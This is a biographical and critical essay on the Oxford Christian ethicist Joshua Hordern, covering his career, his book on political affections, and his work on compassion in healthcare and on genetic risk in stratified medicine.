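# The career and work of Joshua Hordern, Christian ethicist at Oxford

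## Education, academic posts and public offices

Joshua Hordern is Professor of Christian Ethics at the University of Oxford, a Fellow of Harris Manchester College and an ordained minister of the Church of England. Christian ethics, also called moral theology, is the study of how people should live, based on Christian scripture and tradition. Much of his work is in political theology, the study of political life, authority and belonging in the light of beliefs about God. He has written two monographs, *Political Affections* (2013), on emotions in politics, and *Compassion in Healthcare* (2020). He also directs the Oxford Healthcare Values Partnership, a network that studies values in medicine, and co-founded the Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence (OCTAI).

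Christian ethics covers any question about what people owe one another and what they ought to trust or want, including those raised by medicine and AI. The McDonald Centre, an Oxford research centre where Hordern is a senior fellow, argues that genetic engineering and AI reopen the question of what a human life is for. On *Professor Joshua Hordern*, his page at Oxford's Faculty of Theology and Religion, Hordern writes that he studies the ethos of institutions in healthcare. In AI, he studies how the technology affects formation, the gradual shaping of people's desires, loyalties and judgement by practices, institutions and tools. He has also worked with doctors, sitting on an ethics committee of the Royal College of Physicians and co-writing its 2018 report on medical professionalism.

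### Education and the Cambridge years

Hordern read Literae Humaniores, Oxford's degree in classical languages, ancient history and philosophy, at New College. He then took a master's degree in Christian ethics at Oxford, according to the Global Faculty Initiative's profile *Joshua Hordern*, before moving to Edinburgh for a doctorate. The profiles give no dates for the Oxford degrees. His Edinburgh thesis, *Political affections* (Hordern, 2010), is about the part emotions play in holding a political society together, and its third chapter covers political representation and law. His 2013 book has the same main title and subject.

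His supervisor was Oliver O'Donovan, an Anglican priest and one of the most influential Protestant moral theologians in Britain. According to Mars Hill Audio's *Oliver O'Donovan*, O'Donovan was born in London in 1945, became Regius Professor of Moral and Pastoral Theology at Oxford in 1982, and was a professor at Edinburgh from 2006 until he retired in 2012. He draws political concepts such as authority and judgement from the Bible's account of Israel and Christ, rather than taking them ready-made from modern political theory. Hordern uses a similar method in his thesis, moving back and forth between moral concepts and biblical texts and correcting the concepts as he goes.

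Reviewers of Hordern's *Political Affections* (2013) noticed its debt to Oliver O'Donovan. One, in Reformation21, described it as in some ways an "affective" companion to O'Donovan's political theology, and another, in the *Journal of Theological Studies*, placed it "very much in the school of Oliver O'Donovan". O'Donovan is a past president of the Society for the Study of Christian Ethics, and Hordern now sits on its committee.

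After Edinburgh, Hordern held three posts in Cambridge: a junior research fellowship at Wolfson College (a fixed-term post for an early-career scholar), the associate directorship of the Kirby Laing Institute for Christian Ethics, and a lectureship in the university's Faculty of Divinity. None of his profiles gives dates for these posts. Since his thesis is from 2010 and he was back in Oxford in 2012, they were probably short and may have overlapped.

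The institute dates from 2006, according to its successor, the Kirby Laing Centre, when an Oxford organisation called the Whitefield Institute took a new name and moved to Tyndale House, a centre for biblical research in Cambridge. Its purpose at the launch, according to Christian Today's *New Institute for Christian Ethics to Open in Cambridge*, was to promote the study and understanding of faith in relation to public life, which is close to what Hordern has done since.

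On 5 May 2011 voters in Risbygate ward, in Bury St Edmunds, elected Hordern to St Edmundsbury Borough Council as a Conservative. The East Anglian Daily Times reported that he took the second of the ward's two seats with 520 votes, behind an independent with 840 and ahead of the Green candidate by 70. The Conservatives won 38 of the council's 45 seats.

Hordern, who had just written at length about political representation, served a little over a year as a local councillor and resigned before the end of his term. Teale's *Risbygate Ward*, a page in an archive of local election results, lists the resulting by-election on 15 November 2012. It gives no reason for the resignation, but his move to Oxford that year is the likely one. The Green Party gained the seat by 394 votes to the Conservatives' 239, according to the returning officer's notice, Gallin (2012), *Declaration of Result of Poll*.

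### Posts at Oxford

Hordern's post at Oxford has had three titles since 2012. He began as University Lecturer in Christian Ethics, the title King and King use in *Political Affections*, their review of his 2013 book. Oxford later renamed most posts of that kind, and by June 2019 the university's events listing, OxTalks, listed him as Associate Professor. The pages titled *Joshua Hordern* on the Oxford Healthcare Values Partnership and Political Theology Network websites still give that title, so they describe his post as it was before 2022.

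Hordern received his present title in the 2021 round of Oxford's Recognition of Distinction exercise. Harris Manchester College's *Recognition of Distinction 2021* announced it, and the university's list of that round's new professors dates from January 2022. Oxford created these titles in the 1990s to recognise the quality of a scholar's research, and at that time they brought no change of salary or duties. Endowed chairs, such as the Regius chair that O'Donovan once held, are instead posts that a university fills when they fall vacant. Hordern is a full professor but does not hold the Regius chair, which is also in Christian ethics and in the same faculty.

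Hordern does research, supervises postgraduates in Christian ethics and teaches undergraduates on three degree courses: Theology and Religion, Philosophy and Theology, and Theology and Oriental Studies. His faculty page lists eight current doctoral students and five associated researchers. An undated profile on the website of TORCH, the Oxford Research Centre in the Humanities, lists him as coordinator of the Postgraduate Diploma in Theology and Religion.

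Like most Oxford academics, Hordern belongs to a college as well as a faculty. He is a Governing Body Fellow of Harris Manchester College, which admits only students aged 21 or over, and he shares in running it. *Professor Joshua Hordern*, his page on the college's website, also lists him as Harassment Adviser, to whom members can take complaints in confidence. He is also a lecturer in theology at Jesus College, a type of post that mainly involves teaching the college's own undergraduates.

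The McDonald Centre for Theology, Ethics and Public Life, part of the theology faculty, organises research, hosts visiting scholars and holds public events. It dates from 2011 and was endowed by Al McDonald, a former head of McKinsey and staff director in Jimmy Carter's White House. An undated McDonald Centre profile calls Hordern its interim director, so his term has to be dated from those of the directors before and after him. Oxford's Faculty of Theology and Religion reported in its 2022 magazine that Nigel Biggar, who was giving up the Regius chair, would stay on as interim director for 2022–23. The faculty's later notice, *Faculty of Theology and Religion Announces New Regius Professors*, named Luke Bretherton as the next permanent director, and the Church Times dated Bretherton's installation to January 2025. Hordern's term therefore fell somewhere between the second half of 2023 and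 about the start of 2025. He is now a senior fellow of the centre.

### Church offices and recent political theology

Hordern serves as a minister in the parish of Cowley, in east Oxford. He has belonged for about ten years to the Church of England's Faith and Order Commission, and is its vice-chair until 2027. The commission is a group of bishops and theologians who advise the church on doctrine and on its relations with other churches. *Keep discussion about Canterbury and Anglican Communion open, House of Bishops agrees* (Church Times, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the House of Bishops discussed the commission's response to proposals to redescribe the Anglican Communion, the worldwide family of Anglican churches. The commission has also published a study guide to the two oaths and the declaration that ministers must make when they take up office, which appears on the Church of England's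 *Faith and Order Commission* page. These documents are collective and do not necessarily express Hordern's personal views.

His recent political theology is largely about loyalty, betrayal, conscience and covenant, a covenant being a binding promise that creates a lasting relationship, unlike a contract for exchange. He applies these themes to national identity and to the life of the church. The most public result is *A Voice in the Wilderness*, a volume of essays that he edited with Graham Tomlin, a former bishop, and that SCM Press published in April 2026. The subtitle is the book's question: *Why Should We Listen to the Church of England?*

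The question is especially pressing in England because the Church of England is the established church. It has legal ties to the state that no other church there has, the monarch is its supreme governor, and some of its bishops sit in the House of Lords. Most people in England do not attend its services, so what could justify its place in government and public debate?

Hordern led the project behind the book in partnership with Tomlin's Centre for Cultural Witness at Lambeth Palace, beginning with a fellowship from TORCH. The McDonald Centre's *The Public Legitimacy of the Church of England* describes the project's events. A consultation in January 2023 brought members of parliament, bishops and academics to Lambeth Palace Library. An academic symposium on the legal, theological and historical arguments followed in March, and a three-day course for serving bishops in October. The McDonald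 Centre devoted its annual conference on 10 June 2024 to the subject. Pusey House, an Anglican centre in Oxford, listed Hordern among the speakers, along with the historian Tom Holland, the Coptic Orthodox Archbishop of London and Jonathan Chaplin, director of the Kirby Laing Institute when it opened in Cambridge.

The book has eighteen contributors. TORCH's *A Voice in the Wilderness* names Holland, the former attorney general Dominic Grieve, the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards Daniel Greenberg and the Bishop of Lancaster, Jill Duff. The publicity presents the book as something other than a one-sided defence of establishment, but also as a collection of the reasons why people "cherish" the church's place in society. When Church Society (2026), an evangelical Anglican body, interviewed the two editors for its podcast, the discussion turned to reasons for resisting disestablishment.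 This suggests that the contributors disagree more about the reasons for the church's established status than about whether it should keep it. The favourable notices on the project's web page are weak evidence because they are endorsements, one of them from a fellow of the McDonald Centre.

Hordern's own chapter, *A legitimate witness* (2026), is about loyalty to the Church of England's "inheritance of faith". The phrase echoes the preface to the Declaration of Assent, the statement of belief that every minister of the church makes. The preface asks ministers for loyalty to that inheritance. Judging by the title alone, Hordern seems to connect the church's claim to be heard in public with its faithfulness to what it has received, whereas a secular defender might point to its schools or food banks.

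In 2026 Hordern co-edited two journal projects on the relation of church and state. The first, with Paul Billingham, was a special issue of the *Oxford Journal of Law and Religion* on integralism, the view, mostly Roman Catholic, that the state should help direct people towards their spiritual good and defer to the church in doing so. The second, with Eric Gregory, who convenes the Oxford-Princeton Seminar in Christian Ethics with him, was a section of *Studies in Christian Ethics* on Christianity and liberal political thought. It centres on *English Public Theology* by Joan Lockwood O'Donovan, a political theologian and Oliver O'Donovan's wife. Hordern wrote the closing paper, *On Public Commands, Affections and Christian Nationalism* (2026), which applies the work on emotions from his first book to Christian nationalism, a movement that has become much more prominent since that book appeared.

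These are only some of the works Hordern has edited. An editor chooses the question and the contributors, but the contributors make their own arguments, so the list below is better evidence of Hordern's interests than of his views.

| Year | Collection | Journal or publisher |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | *New Conversations in Islamic and Christian Political Thought* | *The Muslim World*; *Studies in Christian Ethics* |
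| 2017 | *Personalised Medicine* | *The New Bioethics* |
| 2018 | *Marketisation, Ethics and Healthcare* | Routledge |
| 2018 | *Concepts of Disease* | *Theology* |
| 2019 | *The Politics of Diakonia* (on service and its institutions) | *Political Theology* |
| 2020 | *The heart in medicine, history and culture* | *Medical Humanities* |
| 2021 | *Illuminating the Darker Side of Ageing* | *Journal of Population Ageing* |
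| 2026 | Special issue on integralism | *Oxford Journal of Law and Religion* |
| 2026 | Special section on Christianity and liberal political thought | *Studies in Christian Ethics* |
| 2026 | *A Voice in the Wilderness* | SCM Press |
| 2026 | *Wounded Shepherds* (on trauma in Christian ministry) | SCM Press |

Five of the seven collections up to 2021 are about health and illness. The 2026 titles return to politics and the church, although *Wounded Shepherds* and its practical companion, *Out of the Depths*, fall somewhere between the two interests. Isabelle Hamley, one of his co-editors on *Wounded Shepherds*, was secretary of the Faith and Order Commission for several years.

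Hordern is also a principal investigator on two other research projects. Augustinian Resemblances studies how Augustine, the North African bishop who died in 430, gives Anglican, Roman Catholic, Reformed and Orthodox Christians a shared theological language, according to the faculty's *Augustinian Resemblances* page. A McDonald Centre call for papers credits Alberto Garzoni, one of Hordern's doctoral students, and David Bennett, a postdoctoral researcher, with creating the project. Hordern chaired the opening session of its symposium in December 2025, on Augustine's picture of Christ as a physician, and the project was a partner in Pusey House's *Receiving Augustine*, a conference planned for November 2026. His profiles give little information about the other project, Christian Political Thought for British Public Life, beyond its title and that he leads it.

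## The 2013 book on emotions in politics

In *Political Affections: Civic Participation and Moral Theology*, published in January 2013, Hordern tries to explain why so many citizens of Western democracies feel that politics has little to do with them. Part of his answer is that political theorists have misunderstood emotions. He argues that emotions such as joy, anger and shame are ways of understanding what is good and bad, and that members of a society need to share them to act together. The book keeps the main terms and most of the plan of his Edinburgh thesis, so the thesis is a good guide to the early steps of the argument. He seems to have added the discussion of healthcare later.

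### The democratic deficit

The "democratic deficit" is the gap between the institutions that make political decisions and the people who live under them. The usual evidence for it is low turnout, especially in European elections. Hordern thinks turnout is a shallow measure, and in the thesis he looks at resentment instead. One of his examples is the "metric martyrs", market traders who got into trouble for using the old British weights and measures.

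He takes up the political philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between a moral community, whose members share an understanding of life, and a legal community, whose members live under the same laws. In the European Union the two no longer coincide. Most theorists respond by asking how to make institutions more legitimate, for example through open debate and accountable representatives. Hordern does not object to this, but he also asks what a "shared understanding" is, and he thinks it consists largely of affections. King and King miss this point when they take the deficit to mean a decline in individual rights and freedoms, since a state can protect rights well and still have citizens who feel no attachment to it.

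Hordern puts some of the blame on theories that treat politics as a contract. John Rawls, the most influential modern contract theorist, asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Grief over a neighbour's lost job plays no part in that choice. Hordern thinks conservatives do little better, because Edmund Burke and Roger Scruton both appeal to public feeling but never define it.

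### Affections as a kind of understanding

By "affections" Hordern means everything that people usually call emotions, including hatred and envy. He avoids "emotion" because it suggests something sudden and irrational.

Hordern's case for treating affections as understanding begins with the difference between anger and a stomach ache. Anger, unlike a stomach ache, is always at someone or over something, and it makes sense to ask an angry person whether the anger is reasonable. Philosophers call this "aboutness" intentionality, which is unrelated to acting on purpose. An affection also includes a verdict on its object. To fear a thing is to take it to be dangerous, and to be indignant is to take something to be wrong. The book uses the term "evaluative intentionality" to mean that a feeling is about something and contains a sense of how good or bad that thing is.

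This sets Hordern against David Hume, who held that passions contain no thought, and William James, who held that an emotion is the feeling of a change in the body. One objection to his view is that some emotions, such as general anxiety, have no object. Hordern repeats two replies from other philosophers, that these are moods or that they have an object the person has not yet noticed. The second reply is hard to test, since one can always suppose an unnoticed object. But he needs only the weaker claim, which is difficult to deny, that emotions are commonly about something.

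If he is right, this matters considerably for politics, because people can put an understanding into words, argue about it and come to share it, which they cannot do with an ache. A group that shares an evaluation also has a common interest to pursue.

### The debate with Martha Nussbaum

Much of this comes from Martha Nussbaum, the American philosopher who wrote *Upheavals of Thought* (2001). Hordern agrees with her that emotions are intelligent judgements of value, that people can correct them, and that compassion matters in politics. In her account, an emotion typically concerns something important to a person's own flourishing that the person does not fully control. Her main example is her grief at her mother's death. Hordern also reflects on his own mother's death in his book, as Andy Draycott noted in his review for Reformation21.

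Their first disagreement is about joy. If emotions typically register how vulnerable people are, then grief and fear are the standard cases, and joy in something settled and safe is an exception. Nussbaum admits such joys exist but gives them a small place. For Hordern they are central, because he believes that God made the world good and that human beings are at home in it, even though sin has damaged both.

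They also disagree about who decides which emotions should guide public policy. Nussbaum wants compassion "within the limits of reason", and she sets those limits with a list of basic human capabilities, which judges interpret. Hordern replies that this only raises the question of which judges. In the thesis he wondered whether she would still trust them if a Supreme Court majority felt no compassion for women seeking abortions. His question became a practical one in 2022, when the court ended the constitutional right to abortion.

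Michael Jaycox, in the most critical of the reviews, accepts that emotions are intelligent and can motivate people in public life, and says that Hordern understands Nussbaum's theory of emotion quite well. But he thinks Hordern misrepresents her wider moral thought by accusing her of individualism and of denying that there is a stable moral order. Jaycox seems right about this, since Nussbaum's list of capabilities is a claim about what every human being needs to flourish. Hordern's points about joy and about judges are stronger, and neither depends on the accusation.

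### What affections can get right and wrong

A judgement can be mistaken, so Hordern has to say what would make an affection true or false. He uses the phrase "order of value" at two levels. Every community ranks what matters to it, and its members sort their feelings by that ranking. He believes a created order of value lies behind all these rankings, in which things have real worth and fit together for real purposes because God made them so. A community's ranking may match that order closely or badly.

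Hordern takes the idea of a created order from Oliver O'Donovan, his doctoral supervisor. In O'Donovan's theology, sin has damaged the moral order but people can still discover it, and the resurrection of Christ confirms that God has not abandoned it. Moral learning is then the discovery of an order that already exists.

Hordern takes from Augustine the principle that an emotion's cause and object are what matter about it. Augustine asked why a person felt a passion and about what, whereas the Stoics had asked whether a wise person should feel passions at all. Travis Pickell opens his review with Augustine's line "My love is my weight", which compares love to the force that carries a stone down and a flame up. Hordern similarly describes affections as "attracted", meaning that good things draw them out of people, rather than people simply deciding to have them.

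Augustine also thought that fallen human beings keep a faint light by which they go on seeking joy, often in the wrong places. Hordern connects this with the French philosopher Jean-Yves Lacoste, who holds that affections show what is valuable only in a half-light and calls this poverty of knowledge "penury". A feeling gives people a starting point for thinking, and they then have to talk about it. In the thesis, Hordern compares people's affections to watchmen on a city wall. One cries that dawn has come, and the other looks and either agrees or says it is only the morning star. Hordern calls this checking "intersubjective verification".

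He also has to explain how affections last, since a political society cannot depend on passing moods. He rejects the Aristotelian answer that good character keeps them steady. He argues that people know their own characters poorly and that someone who relies on being virtuous will be slow to repent. He instead attributes lasting affections to memory, which institutions help a society to keep. Jaycox finds his argument against the virtue account weak and driven by a prior wish to discredit Aristotle. Peter Hampson, who reviewed the book in *New Blackfriars*, was also unconvinced by this part.

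### An illustration: shame at a national wrong

To take an example that is not from the book, suppose newly opened archives show that a country's officials tortured prisoners in a colony seventy years ago and that ministers hid it. Many citizens born since then feel ashamed.

On Hordern's account, they understand that the prisoners had a worth that the officials violated. They also understand that the country is theirs, since people are not usually ashamed of what strangers do.

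Yet their shame may mislead them. Some may care mainly about how the country now looks abroad, so a quick apology would relieve them but do little for the survivors. Others may blame the guards and overlook the ministers. Still others, raised on a proud story about the empire, may feel no shame at all.

Discussion could correct each of these mistakes. Survivors could describe what happened and what they want now, and historians could establish who gave the orders. A parliamentary committee could hear both in public. Citizens who had worried about reputation might come to see that the survivors care more about a pension and an honest record. Hordern distinguishes reflection, which is thinking about what is good or bad in a situation, from deliberation, which is deciding what to do about it. Shame can prompt both, but it is not enough to bring either to a conclusion. If parliament then set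 aside a day of remembrance, the next generation could share the shame and keep learning from it.

In the thesis, Hordern uses the 2009 scandal over British MPs' expenses as a real example. Public anger made the politicians ashamed, and their shame led to a sense that something had to change. MPs were quick to say they understood how people felt, but Hordern complains that hardly anyone tried to work out what those feelings meant.

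The illustration is easy because the archives settle the facts. Jaycox objects that Hordern passes too quickly over contested memories, where one community celebrates what another mourns. Hordern says in the thesis that people may dispute what a memory means and may confirm one another in a mistake, but he offers no procedure for such cases beyond further discussion.

### Loyalty, trust and the churches

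Affections attach to particular people and places, so Hordern expects loyalty to begin locally. In his own summary of the book, he presents the renewal of local affections, through effective political representation, as the main way to revive participation, trust and concern for other countries. People come to trust those in authority when they see them promoting what the community rightly values. His biblical models are the festivals in Deuteronomy, at which Israel rejoiced together under a shared law, and the early church in Luke and Acts.

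This puts him between the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas and Scruton. Habermas hoped that citizens would become loyal chiefly to the principles of their constitution, which could extend beyond the nation. Scruton mourned an England of shared customs and landscape. Hordern shares Scruton's sense of place but wants loyalty to reach further, and writes that "local loves are the fertile soil in which more wide-ranging loves may grow". He even sees political benefits in "a limited ethnocentricity".

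Jaycox finds this alarming. He thinks Hordern plays down the dangers of emotional nationalism and offers no universal standard of justice for restraining a government, and he points to the history of European fascism. Hordern's safeguard is the local church. Its members belong to a place, but their worship directs their highest loyalty to God, so they can love their country and still criticise it. Their common life of praise and reconciliation may also teach their neighbours to trust one another. This works only where churches behave as he describes, and many have endorsed nationalism instead.

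Hordern returned to the problem in his 2026 paper on Christian nationalism, where he considers how Christians might free their affections from what Joan Lockwood O'Donovan sees as liberalism's distorting preoccupation with individual rights. This is unlikely to reassure a critic like Jaycox, since individual rights are one of the universal standards people most often use against nationalism.

Hampson commends Hordern's choice of thinkers and his habit of building on secular arguments rather than trying to demolish them. But he has different doubts about the churches. He mentions the book's "soft conservatism" and suspects that an evangelical answer centred on praise may not be enough to change politics. He would like more about solidarity, shared decision-making and the poor.

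### Citizens who do not share the theology

The main difficulty is whether this account can guide people who do not believe in a created moral order. Part of Hordern's answer is that their affections respond to that order anyway. His thesis gives the example of a deeply selfish man who rejoices at the sight of his newborn child because the child is good, whatever the father believes. Hordern also hopes to persuade unbelievers, who would have some reason to take theology seriously if it explained settled joy better than Nussbaum does. He thinks churches should show in practice what they cannot prove.

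An atheist could accept much of the book, including its account of evaluative intentionality, the need to discuss feelings and the importance of local loyalty. A problem arises when people still disagree about what something is worth after long discussion. Hordern believes there is a true answer, but citizens have no agreed way of finding it. He criticises Nussbaum for handing such disputes to judges, but judges do at least reach a decision.

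He seems to accept that the disagreement will continue. Timothy Gorringe, who found the early chapters instructive, quotes his expectation of "a boisterous but reasonable conflict of affective understanding". Hordern developed the idea in *Loyalty, conscience and tense communion* (2014), an article on how the shared convictions of religious citizens should inform public debate. It compares Nussbaum with Jonathan Edwards, the eighteenth-century American theologian of religious affections. He argues that Edwards claimed too much knowledge for the affections of believers. He thinks Nussbaum does better, because her theory lets other people criticise religious convictions, but he finds it incompatible with her support for Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which people with different beliefs accept the same political principles, each for their own reasons.

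Hordern proposes a "tense communion" instead, a fellowship of people who differ in belief but share a concern. A Muslim, a Christian and an atheist might all be troubled by conditions in a local prison and work together to improve them, while disagreeing about why prisoners matter. They could bring their deepest loyalties into the discussion, and the tension between them would remain. This is a more realistic picture of a mixed society than agreement on principles, and it suits a theory in which everyone's understanding is partial. But it provides no way to decide what to do if the three want different things for the prison, so they would still need votes, courts or compromise.

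It is also unclear how many secular readers the book reached. Draycott especially enjoyed its readings of scripture and wanted more of them, but he found the dense prose "alienating" and the practical examples thin. He also noticed that Hordern seemed to be writing for political philosophers in a series for theologians. Most of the reviews appeared in theological or Christian journals, except for James Mellon's in *Political Studies Review*. In an extract on the University of Oxford's page for the book, Mellon singles out the link between loyalty and joy as worth thinking about, and says liberal democracies do not usually make it.

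## Healthcare values, compassion and genetic data

From 2014 Hordern took his ideas about emotions to doctors, hospital managers and cancer researchers. He began with compassion, one of the affections he had already written about. He uses the word to mean understanding another person's affections and seeking to share and relieve their suffering.

### The Healthcare Values Partnership

Hordern started the Healthcare Values Partnership with Andrew Papanikitas, a GP and a research fellow at Harris Manchester College. The partnership says the idea came out of an event on compassion that Papanikitas led at the Royal Society of Medicine, but it gives no founding date. The earliest dated activity in TORCH's *Compassion in Healthcare* is a poster presentation in April 2014. Three meetings followed later that year, including one on whether anyone can teach compassion.

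The partnership tries to build working relationships between patients, researchers, clinicians, managers and policy makers. Its funders include the Wellcome Trust, the British Academy and the Arts and Humanities Research Council. One of its partners, Oxford University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust, had made "delivering compassionate excellence" a strategic objective, and Hordern helped run workshops on what the phrase meant for patients and staff. According to TORCH, he also co-wrote reports on how individual clinical services at the trust could strengthen compassion.

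His main scientific partner was S:CORT, a bowel cancer consortium funded by the Medical Research Council and Cancer Research UK. It works on stratified medicine, which groups patients by genetic or molecular markers to predict risk or choose treatment. Many people call this personalised or precision medicine. Tim Maughan, an Oxford oncologist who has worked closely with Hordern, considers "stratified" the more rigorous term, since "personalised" suggests a treatment designed for one person (Maughan 2017, *The Promise and the Hype of ‘Personalised Medicine’*).

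The partnership's largest conference on the subject, in September 2016, had sessions on hype, the communication of risk, data sharing, and how health services decide what to pay for. Hordern chaired the opening session and spoke in the session on risk. Several talks became articles in the 2017 issue of *The New Bioethics* that he co-edited. TORCH lists no events after June 2019, though Hordern still directs the partnership.

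### Medical professionalism and the Oxford curriculum

In 2018 the Royal College of Physicians published a report that Hordern wrote with two doctors, Jude Tweedie and the college's president, Jane Dacre. Junior doctors had recently gone on strike, and nearly half of the doctors in one survey had described their morale as low or very low. *Advancing medical professionalism* (Tweedie, Hordern and Dacre, 2018) kept the college's existing definition of professionalism as the values, behaviours and relationships that underpin public trust in doctors, and described seven roles that a doctor has to fill: healer, patient partner, team worker, manager and leader, advocate, learner and teacher, and innovator.

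They focus on the healer and define healing as relieving suffering, including suffering that standard treatments cannot relieve. They recommend practical steps such as greeting patients well, listening actively, and sometimes having a difficult conversation with a dying patient instead of prescribing more treatment. They define compassion as recognising suffering and acting to reduce it, which is close to Hordern's definition without the theology.

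It is hard to tell how much of the report's text Hordern wrote, because Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, added to it and edited it extensively. Hordern's influence is easier to see in the three workshops behind the report, which the college held jointly with a research project he led. One was on "calling, compassion and citizenship" and another on markets and management, both long-standing interests of his.

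Tweedie and colleagues think professionalism is a better answer to doctors' discontent than "wellbeing", because it includes patients, colleagues and institutions as well as the doctor. But good professional habits have limited effect in a badly staffed hospital. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a paediatrician whose conviction for manslaughter shocked the profession, was doing the work of three registrars on the day of the events that led to it. Their report discusses her case and failures of systems, but most of its advice is for individual doctors.

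Tweedie and colleagues thought it would "seem extreme at the moment" to insist that doctors study the humanities. Oxford has since come close to doing so. According to an older profile from Oxford's Centre for the History of Science, Medicine and Technology, Hordern co-led a project, based on the report, to bring humanities scholarship into the university's medical degree, beginning with neurology, psychiatry, palliative care and pain. The project grew into a compulsory curriculum on professionalism and the humanities for all undergraduate medical students. An interdisciplinary team designed the curriculum, which won a Vice-Chancellor's Award for Education in 2025. Because it is compulsory, it is probably Hordern's most lasting practical result in medicine, though the award does not show that the students became more compassionate doctors.

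### Compassion, pilgrimage and civic life

In *Compassion in Healthcare*, Hordern (2020) identifies three problems with compassion: it has become entangled in politics, its meaning is unclear, and it threatens to burn out the people who show it. The lack of clarity has practical effects. In the chapter *What's Wrong with 'Compassion'?*, he argues that compassion can decay into simply doing what the sufferer wants. He also considers the view that a modern liberal society has no right to demand compassion from its health workers.

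His first remedy is the idea of pilgrimage. He uses the Latin word *peregrinatio*, which means being away from home, whether or not one is travelling. Everyone is passing through life, so a nurse and a patient meet as fellow travellers. In a June 2021 handout, also called *Compassion in healthcare*, Hordern quotes a scholar of Augustine who separates two senses of the word. All human beings are away from home, but only believers think of themselves as travelling towards God. An atheist could accept the first sense without the second, which may be why Hordern writes of "wayfarers and pilgrims".

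The image is meant to encourage humility. Augustine held that people ultimately belong either to the city of God or to the earthly city, but that the living can rarely tell who belongs to which. On this view, a Christian doctor has no grounds for treating an unbelieving patient as an outsider. The image also limits what people should expect of medicine. Hordern's handout opens with the ethicist Allen Verhey's complaint that people look to medicine to save them from mortality. If life is a passage, a doctor who cannot cure a patient may still offer companionship.

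Hordern's second remedy is a clearer account of compassion that separates its nature from its content. By nature, compassion is both a kind of understanding and a feeling, and it aims to relieve suffering. He adds that it is consensual, often "intercorporeal" (passing between bodies, for example through touch) and potentially persuasive. Its content depends on the people involved. For example, two women might learn that they have the same incurable cancer. One dreads leaving her small children, while the other believes her days are in God's hands and is mainly afraid of pain. A compassionate doctor would try to understand and help both, but would need to say and do different things for each.

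Hordern seems to have changed his emphasis on compassion over time. In *Compassion in primary and community healthcare* (2018), he defined it as "an attribute of a person's affective understanding". By 2021 he was describing it as mainly a quality of relationships, and only sometimes a virtue that an individual has. This fits the doubts he expressed in his first book about relying on good character. It may also help with burnout, because nurses would no longer have to sustain compassion on their own. But they would still have to maintain a relationship with each patient, with the same workload.

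The third remedy is to see healthcare as part of civic life, which citizens share despite their different beliefs about illness and death. In one text, the Healthcare Values Partnership describes compassion as involving "a kind of constant civic argument", in which people remind the sick and the well that illness does not make anyone less human. Hordern is particularly concerned about "social death" among frail old people, whom others may stop treating as members of society while they are still alive. His current Harris Manchester College profile says he has also worked on the "covenantal significance" of healthcare to national identity. The phrase suggests he sees a health service as something citizens owe one another, not only as a service they pay for.

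Charlie Bell, a priest who reviewed the book in *Studies in Christian Ethics*, called it "steeped in theology and practice" and recommended it to medical and civic readers as well as theologians. The theologian Neil Messer praised its "theologically grounded social theory of compassion". The publisher chose both extracts for its publicity, and Messer had spoken at one of the partnership's conferences, so they are weak evidence of what a sceptical doctor would think.

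### Genetic risk and self-knowledge

Hordern's main text on health data is *Self-Knowledge and Risk in Stratified Medicine* (Hordern, 2017), a short article from the 2017 journal issue. It begins with a joke by the geneticist Peter Donnelly, who said that cheap DNA sequencing had made it possible to "Know thyself… cheaply". Donnelly thought the saying came from the Bible, but it is Greek, and Hordern uses the mistake to ask what sort of self-knowledge a genetic test provides.

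He makes four claims:

- Genetic information hardly deserves the name "self-knowledge", because it has so little effect on what people do.
- Doctors and patients should resist the temptation to see a person's future only in terms of molecules.
- Anyone who wants to change people's behaviour has to engage with their culture, values and beliefs.
- People come to know themselves in compassionate company with others, even when they disagree about much else.

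His evidence for the claim about behaviour is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier trials. Hollands, French and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour*, screened 10,515 abstracts and found 18 suitable studies. In each, researchers gave one group of adults a DNA-based estimate of their disease risk. The comparison group received either another kind of estimate, such as one based on family history, or none. People can reduce their risk of each of the diseases studied by changing their behaviour.

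| Behaviour | Studies | Participants | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up smoking | 6 | 2,663 | Odds ratio 0.92 (0.63 to 1.35) |
| Diet | 7 | 1,784 | Standardised difference 0.12 (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Physical activity | 6 | 1,704 | Standardised difference −0.03 (−0.13 to 0.08) |

An odds ratio of 1 or a standardised difference of 0 means no effect. None of these results was statistically significant, although the one for diet was close. The information did not make people more anxious or depressed either. Hollands and colleagues judged most of the evidence to be low quality, so a small effect remains possible.

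Later research has not changed the picture much. *Components, prospects and challenges of personalized prevention*, a 2023 review, cites newer trials in which genetic advice did increase people's motivation, but adds that there is a lack of studies on whether the effect lasts. In *Effect of Knowledge of Personal Metabolic-Trait SNP Genotypes with Tailored Lifestyle Recommendations*, a small 2026 trial of 53 overweight or obese young adults, those who learned about their obesity-related genes had no significant advantage in weight after 18 months. The clearest exception is inherited cancer. According to *Efficacy of polygenic risk scores and digital technologies*, a 2024 trial protocol, genetic results can lead people at risk of familial cancers to go for screening and take their medication.

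The finding is fairly solid for diet and exercise, but it does not rule out that genetic information is self-knowledge. A smoker can know that cigarettes are likely to kill him and still light another. Hollands and colleagues also point out that people's beliefs about their risk of disease, whatever their source, generally have only a small influence on behaviour. The weak effect may therefore have little to do with genes in particular.

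### The "molecular optic"

Hordern takes the phrase "molecular optic" from the social scientists Novas and Rose. It means looking at a person as though their molecular make-up were all they are. Someone who does this may neglect the patient's surroundings and state of mind, and may become fatalistic, treating the genome as a programme that fixes the future. Hordern prefers to describe the body as a system. A patient told about "a genetic fault" may take it as a permanent black mark, whereas saying that cancer is more likely under certain circumstances leaves the patient's future open.

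He does not accuse doctors of this, since they know that a risk estimate describes a group and cannot predict what will happen to one member. But he cites a worry raised in interviews with German physicians that clinicians could become "administrators of markers". He expects the temptation to be greater in drug, insurance and data-trading companies, whose employees do not have to meet patients.

Hordern concedes that the meta-analysis found no sign of fatalism among patients, and says only that a fatalist view of genetics may still be influential. His warning is reasonable, but he has little evidence that the harm is common. Therese Feiler, a colleague in the partnership, is much more severe. In *The Ontology of Personhood* (2018), she argues that enthusiasts for personalised medicine promise patients more control over their lives and then surround them with monitoring gadgets, apps and nudges.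 Hordern's milder warning was probably easier for his scientific partners to accept.

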